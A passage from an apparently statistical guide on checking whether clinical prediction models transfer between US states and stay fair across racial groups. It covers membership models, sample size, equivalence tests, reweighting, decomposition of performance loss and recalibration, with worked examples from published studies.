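A table compares one variable at a time. To measure the overall difference, Debray and colleagues propose a membership model, which uses the clinical model's predictors and the outcome to predict whether a patient comes from the development data or the test data. The closer the membership model's AUC is to 0.5, the more alike the two sets of patients are.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
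|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the membership model | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AUC of the clot model (0.79 in development) | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration-in-the-large of the clot model | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |

Debray and colleagues conclude that Test 1 mostly measured reproducibility and that the other two tests measured transportability. A low membership AUC doesn't guarantee good predictions. The patients in Test 1 were nearly indistinguishable from the development patients, yet the clot model overestimated their risk. Where it predicted 22%, the true risk was about 14%.

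If a single yes-or-no variable is used to distinguish members in one state from those in another, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two states' proportions. Black members make up 12.4% of the Waymark data in Washington and 43.9% in Virginia, so knowing only whether a member is Black gives an AUC of 0.66. A model that also used other characteristics would presumably score higher.

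A high membership AUC shows that the states differ but not whether the difference matters. If hospitals in one state recorded weight in pounds and those in the other used kilograms, the model could tell the states apart even if their patients were alike. Analysts should therefore check which variables the model relies on and refit it without any that differ only because of record-keeping. Fitting it with and without the outcome shows whether the patients' characteristics differ or only their outcomes. Fitting it within each racial group shows whether, for example, Black patients in the two states are alike. Debray and colleagues warn that the model can overfit, so its AUC should be calculated on patients not used to fit it. A plain logistic regression can also miss differences in how characteristics combine. If half of patients are old and half have diabetes in both states, but those with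 diabetes are mostly old in one state and mostly young in the other, only a model that allows for interactions will detect the difference.

Researchers still use the method. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* built a membership model from the outcomes, gender and all the predictors. The method requires patient-level data from both places. Debray and colleagues suggest that developers who cannot share their data publish the mean and standard deviation of the model's predictions on the log-odds scale, so that others can compare them with the figures for their own patients. A wider spread of predictions usually means a higher AUC, as in Tests 2 and 3.

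A maximum mean discrepancy test is an alternative that needs no classifier. The analyst chooses a function, called a kernel, that scores how similar two patients are, and then calculates

MMD² = average similarity within state 1 + average similarity within state 2 − 2 × average similarity between the states

If the two populations are the same, patients are as similar across states as within them, and the result is zero apart from chance. To get a p-value, the analyst shuffles the state labels many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real one. In a simple case, similarity is 1 if two patients are both Black or both not Black, and 0 otherwise. For the Waymark data, this gives 0.783 + 0.507 − 2 × 0.546 = 0.198.

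With a suitable kernel, the test can in principle detect any kind of difference, including the one in the diabetes example above. But the value of 0.198 is hard to interpret on its own, because it depends on the kernel and on how the analyst scales each variable. The test also doesn't identify the variables responsible, and in a large dataset the p-value will nearly always be tiny. The membership model is better for describing a difference. The discrepancy test is more useful as a backup when the membership AUC is close to 0.5, or for images and text, which are hard to tabulate.

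### Patients found in only one state

The fourth check is for types of patients who appear in only one state's data. Oral contraceptive users made up 10% of the development patients in the clot study but 0%, after rounding, of those in Test 2. When Debray and colleagues refitted the model on Test 2, the coefficient for contraceptive use went from 0.76 to −7.02, with a standard error of 58.62. The Test 2 data contain no usable information about contraceptive users, so the model's good performance there is not evidence that it works for them.

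When a group of patients is missing from the development data, the model has to extrapolate to that group in the test state. This could happen if the test state's Medicaid program covers adults without children and the development state's does not. Reweighting, which counts some patients more heavily to make two populations comparable, cannot help when a group is missing from either state's data, because that state has no patients from the group to weight.

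Analysts can find such patients by cross-tabulating the most important characteristics and looking for empty cells, or by examining patients whom the membership model places in one state with near certainty. They should report results for these patients separately, or state that the test does not cover them. Nearly empty cells are also a problem. Matching Michigan's share of Black patients in Stanford's glaucoma data would mean counting each of Stanford's five or fewer Black patients about eight times or more, so the result would depend heavily on those few people.

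### Outcomes, not patients, determine precision

Only patients who had the outcome contribute to the precision of a sensitivity estimate. If a group has 15 such patients and the true sensitivity is 0.60, the standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 15), or about 0.13.

Even if the model is equally sensitive in a second group, one so large that its estimate is almost exact, the measured gap between the groups will rarely be zero. The average size of the gap, ignoring direction, is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 10 percentage points. The table shows how this average changes with the number of outcomes.

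| Outcomes in the smaller group | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Average gap when no true gap exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12.6 points | 35% to 85% | 10 points |
| 50 | 6.9 points | 46% to 74% | 6 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 50% to 70% | 4 points |
| 400 | 2.4 points | 55% to 65% | 2 points |

The precision of a group's sensitivity estimate depends on how many of its patients have the outcome, not on its total size. A group of 53 patients, the size of one group in Waymark's Virginia data, has about 15 patients with the outcome if the rate is 28%. A group of 1,500 with a rate of 1% also has 15, so its sensitivity estimate is no more precise. The false positive rate is usually more precise because most patients do not have the outcome. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, likewise note that the effective sample size for the equalized odds difference is the number of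 patients with the outcome in the smaller group. They add that when a fairness check finds no gap, the result looks the same whether none exists or the group was too small to reveal one.

The glaucoma study shows that a fairness estimate can be based on very few patients. Its main model identified 22 of the 23 glaucoma patients in the Michigan test data, so any difference in sensitivity between races there comes from one missed patient. The equalized odds difference by race was 0.54 in Michigan (95% interval 0.04 to 1.00) and 0.29 at Stanford (0.07 to 0.68). The lower figure does not show that the model was fairer at Stanford, where its overall sensitivity fell to 60%. Mungle and colleagues describe the predictions as fair across groups, though they acknowledge that small numbers limited the fairness analysis.

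Another of their models shows why the type of interval matters. In Michigan, its sensitivity was 100%, with a reported 95% interval from 100% to 100%. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, and when a model misses no patients in a group, every resample of that group also gives 100%. The published percentages suggest that the group had only about 11 patients. At Stanford, the same model found 47% of cases. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Agresti-Coull interval for small samples or extreme proportions. This method adds two successes and two failures to the counts, which for 11 out of 11 would give an interval from roughly 70% to 100%.

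### Why the largest gap comes out too large

With more than two groups, researchers often report the difference between the best and worst results, as the equalized odds difference does. Chance raises some groups' results and lowers others', so the best and worst will usually differ even when the model works equally well in every group. If a model's true sensitivity is 60% in each of five groups, the largest gap will average about 29 percentage points with 15 outcomes per group and 11 points with 100. The model will therefore tend to look less fair in a state with smaller groups, even if it works equally well in a state with larger ones.

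Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common ways of summarizing differences among groups and found that all of them are biased upward. They simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups, and the bias grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. For the variance among groups, they give an exact correction:

true variance = expected observed variance − average squared standard error

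This is the same subtraction that separated real differences between eight states from sampling error in the previous section.

An ordinary bootstrap interval does not fix the problem, because resampling adds a second layer of chance variation to the variation already in the data. In a simulation with 100 groups and no true differences, Lum and colleagues found that the usual 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero in 1,000 runs. Subtracting both layers raised coverage to over 99%, and to between 93% and 95% when the groups differed. On census data about income, the ordinary intervals indicated clear differences in sensitivity by race and age, but the corrected ones included zero. Similarly, the lower limit of 0.04 in the glaucoma study is not evidence of a racial gap, because an equalized odds difference cannot be negative and its interval will almost always lie above zero.

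Many researchers leave out small groups. Suppose four groups have 400 outcomes each and a fifth has 15, all with a true sensitivity of 60%. The largest gap in estimated sensitivity between any two groups will average about 13 points with the small group included and 5 points without it. But if the small group's true sensitivity were 40%, leaving it out would hide a real gap of 20 points. Lum and colleagues warn that excluding small groups can further marginalize people who are already marginalized. Merging small groups into an "other" category can also hide a bad result for one group behind a good result for another.

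Excluding small groups can also make a comparison between states misleading. If Native American patients meet the minimum size in one state but not the other, the two equalized odds differences cover different groups. It is better to set the minimum in advance, calculate the summary figure from groups that meet it in both states, and still report every group's number of outcomes and interval.

### How many patients a test needs

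Researchers used to aim for at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider these rules only a starting point. They simulated tests of the ISARIC 4C model, each with 100 patients, about 43 of whom had the outcome, and assumed the model's predictions were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk still ranged from about 60% to 100% across the tests.

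One way to set the sample size is to calculate how many patients are needed to estimate each performance measure with a chosen precision, then use the largest number. For the ISARIC 4C model, this means 347 patients for the AUC, 423 for the ratio of observed to expected outcomes, and 949 for the calibration slope. Sadatsafavi and colleagues arrive at a higher number, 1,056, partly because they also allow for uncertainty about the model's true performance.

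For measures that depend on a threshold, such as sensitivity, Whittle and colleagues suggest a 95% confidence interval no wider than 10 percentage points. If sensitivity is 60%, an interval that narrow requires 369 patients with the outcome. For ISARIC 4C at a threshold of 30%, they expect a sensitivity of 87%, which requires 178 patients with the outcome and 413 patients in total.

These figures are for a whole population, and reporting results separately for each group requires that many patients in each group. Black patients made up about 4% of the original ISARIC data. If their outcome rate and predicted risks were typical, a test would need more than 10,000 patients in total to estimate the model's sensitivity for Black patients that precisely, and nearly 24,000 to meet the calibration target for them.

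Developers have the same problem. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes an acute kidney injury model for which the recommended minimum development sample was 511 patients. A random sample of that size would include about 370 white, 40 Black and 13 Asian patients. The paper recommends checking how precise predictions would be in each group before building a model.

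### When a study finds no significant gap

A small study can easily miss a large gap. *P-WIN deployment* reports that a model that warns of deterioration in a children's intensive care unit was fair across demographic groups because no difference was statistically significant. Its sensitivity was 83% for white patients and 57% for Black patients (p = 0.07). Judging from the published intervals, the gap could be anywhere from about zero to 52 percentage points, and the result for Black patients is based on roughly 16 events. The analysis also left out groups with fewer than 10 events.

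*Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes equivalence testing instead. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, and conclude that the model is fair only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin. The paper's example requires the ratio of the two groups' results to be between 0.80 and 1.25. This range comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment law, but Watson and colleagues stress that the margin should be a clinical and ethical decision. The intensive care model's estimated ratio was 0.69, which is outside this range.

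The table shows how many patients are needed for an 80% chance of confirming equal sensitivity when it is truly equal. In each part, the other conditions stay at typical values.

| Condition | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Smaller group is 10% of patients | 2,600 |
| Smaller group is 25% of patients | 1,200 |
| Smaller group is 50% of patients | 900 |
| Outcome rate of 1% | 30,700 |
| Outcome rate of 10% | 3,100 |
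| Outcome rate of 50% | 600 |

Watson and colleagues point out that the ratio between two groups depends on whether it compares sensitivities or false negative rates. Sensitivities of 75% and 90% have a ratio of 0.83, which is within the margin. But the model then misses 25% and 10% of cases, so the false negative rates have a ratio of 2.5. Confirming equality takes about 1,200 patients for sensitivity and 11,100 for the false negative rate, although the two measures contain the same information. A margin in percentage points avoids this problem because the gap is 15 points for both measures.

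### Partial pooling across groups

When a group is too small to assess alone, results from other groups can help. Partial pooling moves each group's estimate toward the overall average, and moves imprecise estimates further:

pooled estimate = w × group's own result + (1 − w) × overall average, where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true results. Suppose average sensitivity is 70% and τ is 5 points. A group with a measured sensitivity of 60% gets a pooled estimate of 62% if it has 400 outcomes, but 69% if it has only 15.

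*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) presents a method that predicts each group's result from the characteristics that define it, such as race, sex and age band. The method was considerably more accurate than assessing each group separately, and gave reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. *SureMap* (2024) also estimates all the groups together, and can combine several related evaluations. How much to pool data across groups is still debated. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes choosing between pooled and separate estimates by testing them on held-out data.

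Pooled estimates are more accurate on average, but they assume that a small group is probably much like the others, which is what a fairness test is meant to check. If the true sensitivity in the group with 15 outcomes is 60%, the pooled figure of 69% hides nearly all of the problem. With data from several states, analysts can instead pool results for Black patients across states. This assumes that the model works similarly for a group in each state, but not that it works equally well for every group. Either way, analysts should publish the unpooled results and the number of outcomes in each group, so readers can see how much of an estimate comes from the group's own patients.

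## Finding out why performance changed

When a model does worse in a new state, usually both the mix of patients and how well the model works for a given kind of patient have changed. Analysts can separate the effects of these changes by making one at a time and recomputing the model's performance.

### Standardizing by hand

Suppose a model's sensitivity in the development state is 0.80 in group A and 0.60 in group B, and 90% of the outcomes occur in A. In the test state, sensitivity is 0.75 in A and 0.55 in B, and 55% of the outcomes occur in A.

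| Group figures from | Mix from | Calculation | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development state | Development state | 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Development state | Test state | 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Test state | Test state | 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.55 | 0.66 |

The middle row shows the standardized sensitivity, which is what the model would have had in the development state if that state had the test state's mix. Sensitivity fell by 0.12, of which the change in mix accounts for 0.07 and worse performance within the groups accounts for 0.05.

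The order of the two steps makes no difference here, because sensitivity fell by the same amount in both groups. Suppose instead that it stays at 0.80 in A and falls to 0.50 in B. The decline in B then lowers overall sensitivity by 4.5 points with the test state's mix, but by only 1 point with the development state's mix, because so few of the outcomes there are in B. Analysts should therefore say which mix they used. The test state's own mix is better for measuring how much sensitivity fell for its patients, while a single fixed mix is better for comparing many states.

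A standardized figure can be much less precise than a raw one. If each state has 400 patients with the outcome, the 5-point decline within groups has a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 14 points. Nearly two-thirds of the variance comes from the 40 group B patients in the development state, because standardization raises their weight from 10% to 45%.

The 5-point decline is not necessarily due to the model either, because the case-mix within each racial group may also differ between the states. Separating out this effect requires standardizing on age and severity as well as race.

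### Weighting on many characteristics

In the example above, standardizing amounts to counting each group A patient with the outcome 0.61 times (0.55 / 0.90) and each group B patient 4.5 times (0.45 / 0.10). With a dozen characteristics there are too many combinations to tabulate, so analysts estimate the weights with a membership model like the one in the previous section. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, give each development patient the weight

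w(x) = P(test state | x) / P(development state | x)

A patient with an 80% chance of coming from the test state counts four times, and one with a 20% chance counts a quarter of a time. The standardized sensitivity is then

sum of weights of flagged patients with the outcome / sum of weights of all patients with the outcome

The weights can be used without knowing what fraction of each state's population is in the data, because a different fraction would multiply every weight by the same constant. The weighted AUC counts each pair of patients in proportion to the product of their weights. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues propose standardizing the AUC with membership weights in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, with the same aim of separating differences between samples from a failure of the model to generalize.

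This membership model must leave out the outcome, which Debray and colleagues included in theirs. The aim is to change the mix of patients while keeping the development state's relation between patient characteristics and outcome.

The calculation uses no outcomes from the test state, so researchers can forecast a model's performance there before outcomes are available. Steingrimsson and colleagues prove that the forecast is correct, even for a badly specified model, if patients with the same characteristics have the same risk in both states and every kind of patient in the test state could also occur in the development state. Once outcomes are available, researchers can compare the forecast with the model's actual performance. If the two states' patients overlap enough and the model still does worse than forecast, the risk for a given set of recorded characteristics probably differs between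 the states.

Weak overlap makes the forecast unreliable. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 development patients have a weight of 1 and the other ten, who closely resemble patients in the test state, have a weight of 99. Those ten then make up half of the weighted total. A common measure of what remains is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 1,980² / 99,000 ≈ 40

The 1,000 patients give about as much information as 40 equally weighted ones would. If two of the ten were misclassified, the overall error rate would rise by 10 percentage points.

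Analysts often cap the largest weights. This makes the estimate steadier but biases it, because the weighted patients no longer quite match the target population. *Estimating the impact of stimulant use on initiation of buprenorphine*, which applied clinical trial results to wider populations of people with opioid addiction, trimmed its weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a 2026 framework for similar work on treatment effects, recommends checking overlap before weighting.

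Using fewer variables in the membership model can also help. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a characteristic a prediction error modifier if the size of the model's errors varies with it. A characteristic can distort a comparison only if it is a prediction error modifier and differs between the states. Including a variable that separates the states perfectly but is unrelated to the errors, as the name of the local insurer might be, adds extreme weights without correcting any distortion.

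### What the AUC should have been

An older method needs no patient-level data from the development state. It compares the AUC observed in the test state with a benchmark, the AUC that the model would have there if all its predicted risks were correct. Nieboer and colleagues describe how to calculate it:

1. Apply the model to each patient in the test data to get a predicted risk.
2. Draw an artificial outcome for each patient using that risk, so that a patient at 30% has the outcome in 30% of draws.
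3. Calculate the AUC against the artificial outcomes, and average over at least 100 repetitions.

The difference between the development AUC and the benchmark shows the effect of the new case-mix. The difference between the benchmark and the observed AUC shows how far the model is from being correct in the new population. Refitting the model's coefficients on the test data gives a second benchmark, the highest AUC that could be expected from the same predictors there.

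The table shows four of the 14 studies that Nieboer and colleagues used to test their model for predicting death after brain injury. The model's AUC in the development data was 0.71.

| Study | Observed AUC | Benchmark if the model were correct | AUC after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| SAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

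The first three observed figures are almost the same. In SLIN, the patients were more alike, and the model did about as well as it could. In HIT II, they were more varied, so a correct model would have scored 0.77. The model scored 0.08 below that, although its performance fell by only 0.02. In APOE, the predictors were evidently related to death more strongly than the model assumed. Refitting could not improve the model's ranking of patients, but its predicted risks were probably not extreme enough.

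Nieboer and colleagues used these benchmarks to evaluate a newer permutation test that produces a single p-value. The test shuffles patients between the development and test data, rebuilds the model each time, and checks whether the real AUC is unusually low. In their simulations, it was much more likely to reject a correct model than a wrong one. It rejected the model in up to 39% of samples when only the range of patients had narrowed and the model was still correct, but in at most 3% when the predictor's true effect had weakened by a third.

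The same idea works for sensitivity, and without any simulation:

expected sensitivity = sum of predicted risks of flagged patients / sum of predicted risks of all patients

For group B in the earlier State 2 example, this gives 43%, which matches the observed figure because that model was calibrated. Calculating this for each group shows how large a gap in sensitivity to expect from the patients' risks alone. If the observed gap is much larger, the predictions must be wrong for at least one group.

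Both versions treat the model's predicted risks as correct. If the model is overfitted, those risks will be too spread out in every state, including the one where it was developed, and the benchmark will be too high. Analysts can check for this by also calculating the benchmark on development-state patients who were held back from model fitting. If the model falls short of the benchmark by the same amount in these patients, the move to a new state did not cause the shortfall.

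### Splitting the fall into parts

Inverse-odds weights break down when the states overlap only partly. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this by comparing the two states only on the kinds of patients that are common in both. In this invented example, the two states share only their middle-aged patients:

| Age | Share, development | Share, test | Error rate, development | Error rate, test |
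|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60% | 0% | 10% | – |
| 40 to 64 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| 65 and over | 0% | 60% | – | 40% |

The overall error rate is 14% in the development state and 34% in the test state. The 20-point rise has three parts:

- from all development patients to the shared ones, still in the development state: 14% to 20%, or 6 points
- from the development state to the test state, among shared patients: 20% to 25%, or 5 points
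- from the shared patients to all test patients: 25% to 34%, or 9 points

The 5 points in the middle measure a change in how patient characteristics relate to the outcome, because that comparison uses the same kind of patients from both states. The other 15 points come from differences in patient characteristics. No analysis of these data could show whether outcomes for people over 65 would have been as hard to predict in the development state, because that state's data included no one over 65.

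Real patients rarely divide so neatly. Cai and colleagues define the shared population by a formula that is large only where a kind of patient is common in both states:

s(x) ∝ p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p(x) and q(x) are how common patients with characteristics x are in the development and test states. With equal numbers from each state, a development patient's weight is simply the membership model's probability that the patient came from the test state, and a test patient's weight is the probability of coming from the development state. No weight can exceed 1. A development patient with a 99% chance of coming from the test state would count 99 times under inverse-odds weighting but 0.99 times here. The price is that the middle part describes only the shared patients.

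Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, where the task was to predict who had a job. They built a known fault into each training set to see whether the method would detect it.

| Fault in the training data | Main cause identified | Remedy | Accuracy in the target population |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia data without education, applied to Maryland | Changed relation | Add education as a predictor | 61% to 70% |
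| Only people aged 25 or under | Characteristics rare in training | Train on all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | Different mix of characteristics | Reweight the existing data | 69% to 80% |

People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. In the first row, education was left out, so two people with identical records had different chances of having a job depending on their state. This showed up as a "changed relation", and most of the difference went away once Cai and colleagues added education. The split between patients and relation therefore depends on what is in the records, because an unrecorded difference between patients looks the same as a change in how disease works.

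### Which part dominates between US states

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the method on a much larger scale in a benchmark called WhyShift. It uses census and traffic data, mostly to compare US states. They examined 169 pairs of places in which a model's accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points from one to the other. A changed relation accounted for most of the fall in the great majority of them. (The paper gives the share as 80% in one place and 87% in another.)

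| Move | Prediction | Fall in accuracy | Share due to changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | Income over $50,000 | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Same address a year ago | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Has public health insurance | 16.5 points | 62% |
| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Has public health insurance | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Younger to older Californians | Income over $50,000 | 11.2 points | 0% |

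The researchers created the last shift artificially by sampling different shares of young and old people from one state, because they found few natural cases in which patient characteristics dominated.

They traced much of the Puerto Rico result to college-educated people in fields such as management and education, and guessed that language was the reason. When they added English proficiency to the model, accuracy fell by 2.1 points instead of 10.3. The same variable made no significant difference when they applied the California model to South Dakota, so a predictor that helps in one state may not help in another.

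The type of shift also affects which model to choose. Liu and colleagues trained 22 kinds of model with 200 settings each. In the artificial age shift, models that did better on the development data also did better on the test data (R² = 0.84). The link was much weaker from California to Puerto Rico (R² = 0.19), so picking the best model in California was not a reliable way to find the best one for Puerto Rico. Methods designed to withstand distribution shift did not reliably help. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a version of the study revised in August 2025 to cover 172 pairs and 45 methods, also found these methods no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues) examined 7,650 pairs from three census datasets and also found that changes in how characteristics relate to outcomes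 were more common than changes in the characteristics themselves.

The 80% figure can't be assumed to hold in medicine. None of the data are clinical, and the 169 pairs include only large falls in performance, so they don't represent all moves between states. The income model had only nine predictors, which leaves much unrecorded. Whether someone has public insurance depends on the state's eligibility rules, so the relation between predictors and outcome is almost bound to change between states. But many clinical models also have few predictors, and some predict events that depend on local practice, such as readmission. For these models, the studies give good reason to doubt that the same characteristics carry the same risk everywhere, which is van Amsterdam's condition for stable calibration.

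### Which variables the move acts on

The relation between predictors and outcome could change because of differences in treatment, measurement or diagnosis. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) test each variable separately to find which ones a change of setting affects directly.

The researchers first draw a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. For each variable, they weight the patients so that its direct causes are balanced between the two states, then compare the variable's weighted average in each state. Suppose heart disease is more common in the second state. If that is only because the patients there are older, the difference will disappear once the ages match. If a difference remains, something else about the second state affects heart disease or how doctors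 record it.

One of their examples is a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on patients from 17 sites in two US states and tested it in Colombia. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups grew from about 1 percentage point to 13. The Colombian patients were older, but even after weighting for age and sex, three of the 27 categories of condition differed in frequency between the two countries' data. The photographs also differed, even for patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. For instance, older women with one type of benign growth had a median of three photographs per case in the American data and five in the Colombian data.

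Their other example uses hospital records from a single medical center in Boston, so it tests a model across types of ward, not across states. They trained the model on 17,641 patients in general intensive care units to predict who would stay more than three days, then applied it to 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The gap in accuracy between men and women grew from 1 point to 2.7. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit, but the groups affected were different. The model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units, which a comparison of the sizes of the two gaps would not have shown.

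| Variable | Balanced for | Still different? |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Nothing | Yes |
| Existing illnesses | Age and sex | Yes, for 5 illnesses |
| Treatments | The above, and existing illnesses | Yes |
| Laboratory results and vital signs | The above, and treatments | Not significantly |
| Stay of more than three days | The above, and treatments | Not significantly |

Schrouff and colleagues call this a compound shift, meaning it affects several variables at once. They point to a likely common cause, the reason for admission, which was not an input to the model. Most mathematical guarantees about fairness in a new location assume that only one thing changes, so they do not apply here, and a fairness correction made in the original location may not hold in the new one.

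The two "not significantly" entries are weaker evidence than the three "yes" entries. The tests can miss a real difference in a small sample, and because they compare averages, they would miss a change in spread. The results also depend on the graph. If the researchers had left out an arrow from age to treatment, they could have mistaken a difference in age for a difference in medical practice. Schrouff and colleagues recommend using the tests to find possible problems, not to certify that a variable is unaffected.

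### Finding the patients who lose most

All of these methods can miss a serious decline in a small group, because they explain an average. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, present a procedure called SHIFT that searches for such groups. It splits the change in error in the same order as the first table in this section, patients first and then the relation:

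E₁[e₁(X)] − E₀[e₀(X)] = (E₁[e₀(X)] − E₀[e₀(X)]) + E₁[e₁(X) − e₀(X)]

Here e₀(x) and e₁(x) are the error rates for patients with characteristics x in the development and test states, and E₀ and E₁ are averages over each state's patients. The first bracket is the effect of differences in patient characteristics between the states, and the last term is the effect of a change in how those characteristics relate to outcomes.

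Before starting, the analyst chooses the smallest subgroup worth finding, such as 5% of patients, and the smallest decline that matters. SHIFT then has two stages:

1. It tests whether any subgroup of at least that size has declined by more than the chosen amount because of different patients, and separately because of a changed relation. It uses part of the data to find the most suspicious subgroup and the rest to test it, so that a chance pattern in the first part does not count as evidence.
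2. If it finds one, it tests whether a change in only one variable, or a few, would be enough to explain the decline across subgroups.

In simulations with 8,000 patients from each state, SHIFT's first stage detected a changed relation in 56% of runs, compared with 6% for a maximum mean discrepancy test. It therefore missed a changed relation in nearly half of the runs that had one. It detected a change in patients in 94% of runs, compared with 46% for the other test. These rates come from only 25 simulated datasets.

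The null hypothesis in SHIFT's second stage is that the candidate variable explains the decline, and SHIFT flags the variable when the test fails to reject this. The test rarely rejects when there are few patients, so a small study tends to flag more variables. Singh and colleagues recommend treating flagged variables as candidates for a person to investigate.

The best example of SHIFT's use is a model that predicts unplanned readmission, which was trained at an academic hospital and moved to a safety-net hospital. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits most strongly as an explanation for both kinds of shift. The researchers suspected that this variable meant different things at the two hospitals, and found that the hospitals had extracted it from their records differently.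 After the researchers corrected this, the decline due to different patients was no longer significant. Someone who saw only the raw results might have concluded that the model did not suit the safety-net hospital's poorer patients.

The other example moved a model of public insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall and by 19.4 points in about half of the Louisiana population. SHIFT flagged demographic variables, while a rival method flagged only employment variables. Singh and colleagues compared three repairs: retraining the model for everyone with all the variables, doing the same with only the employment variables, and updating it only for the affected subgroup with the demographic variables.

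| | AUC, everyone (95% interval) | AUC, a subgroup that retraining with all variables harmed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.69 (0.67 to 0.71) | – |
| Retrained for everyone, all variables | 0.73 (0.71 to 0.75) | 0.42 (0.25 to 0.59) |
| Retrained for everyone, employment variables | 0.73 (0.71 to 0.75) | – |
| Updated for the affected subgroup | 0.75 (0.73 to 0.77) | 0.66 (0.47 to 0.84) |

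Retraining the model for everyone with all the variables improved the average but apparently made the model useless for some people. The evidence that a targeted update is better is suggestive at most. The intervals overlap in both columns, and the researchers picked the subgroup in the last column because full retraining had done badly there, which favors the targeted update.

SHIFT defines its subgroups by the combinations of characteristics that go with a large decline in performance, so they need not match any racial or ethnic group. An analyst would have to check the racial makeup of the affected half of Louisiana, for example, to learn whether it is disproportionately Black.

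### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What the analysis finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Each group's results hold up and only the mix differs | Report a standardized figure beside the raw one, and leave the model alone |
| Ranking is as good as the benchmark, but predicted risks are too high or too low in every group | Recalibrate |
| Predicted risks are right, but the clinic flags too many or too few patients for its purpose | Change the threshold |
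| A variable or outcome has a different meaning in the two states' records | Fix the data and repeat the test |
| The model does badly for patients who are rare in the development data | Retrain with more of them, or give them more weight |
| The same characteristics carry a different risk | Add a missing predictor, or retrain on local outcomes |
| The development data have no such patients, or the test has too few outcomes to tell | Do not use the model for these patients yet |

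Data problems should come first, since every other diagnosis assumes that the variables mean the same thing in both places.

The simplest form of recalibration adds one constant to every patient's predicted log-odds. Another form also multiplies the log-odds by a slope, which makes predictions more or less extreme. Neither changes the ranking of patients, as long as the slope is positive and the correction is the same for everyone. The model in *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, a 2026 study of lung inflammation after radiotherapy, is a clear candidate for recalibration. Its AUC was 0.71 in the development data and 0.72 in a new group of patients. The calibration slope was still close to 1, but calibration-in-the-large was −1.04, so a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to a true risk of about 26%. The new group had only 100 patients, 25 of them with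 the outcome, so the size of the correction is uncertain. In *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*, a simple recalibration made a Framingham model for high blood pressure nearly as useful in Norway as the best models built there.

Recalibration also changes who gets flagged. With the correction from the radiotherapy study, a predicted risk of 30% becomes 13%, which would put a patient below a 20% threshold. A clinic that chose 20% by weighing benefits against harms should keep that threshold after recalibrating, but a clinic that chose it only because it flagged a manageable number of people has to choose a new one.

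Recalibration can't help when a model ranks people's risks in the wrong order. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* (2026) tested a model for predicting falls that had an AUC of 0.83 in older people. The AUC was 0.78 among working-age users of mental health services and 0.70 among working-age people with learning disabilities. The study suggests adding new predictors for people with learning disabilities. Their AUC might be lower because the predictors work differently in this group, or just because its members are more alike. A benchmark AUC would help to distinguish these explanations.

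If the patients differ but the relation between predictors and outcome has not changed, developers can refit the model on the data they already have, giving more weight to patients like those in the new state. Steingrimsson and colleagues point out that this helps only if the model is misspecified, because weighting a model that already gives every kind of patient the right risk just makes it less precise. If the relation has changed, developers need outcomes from the new state, but perhaps not many. Liu and colleagues added 250 people from Puerto Rico to their California data, and accuracy improved more when all 250 came from the group in which the relation had changed most than when they were drawn from the whole population.

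### Why recalibration should not be automatic

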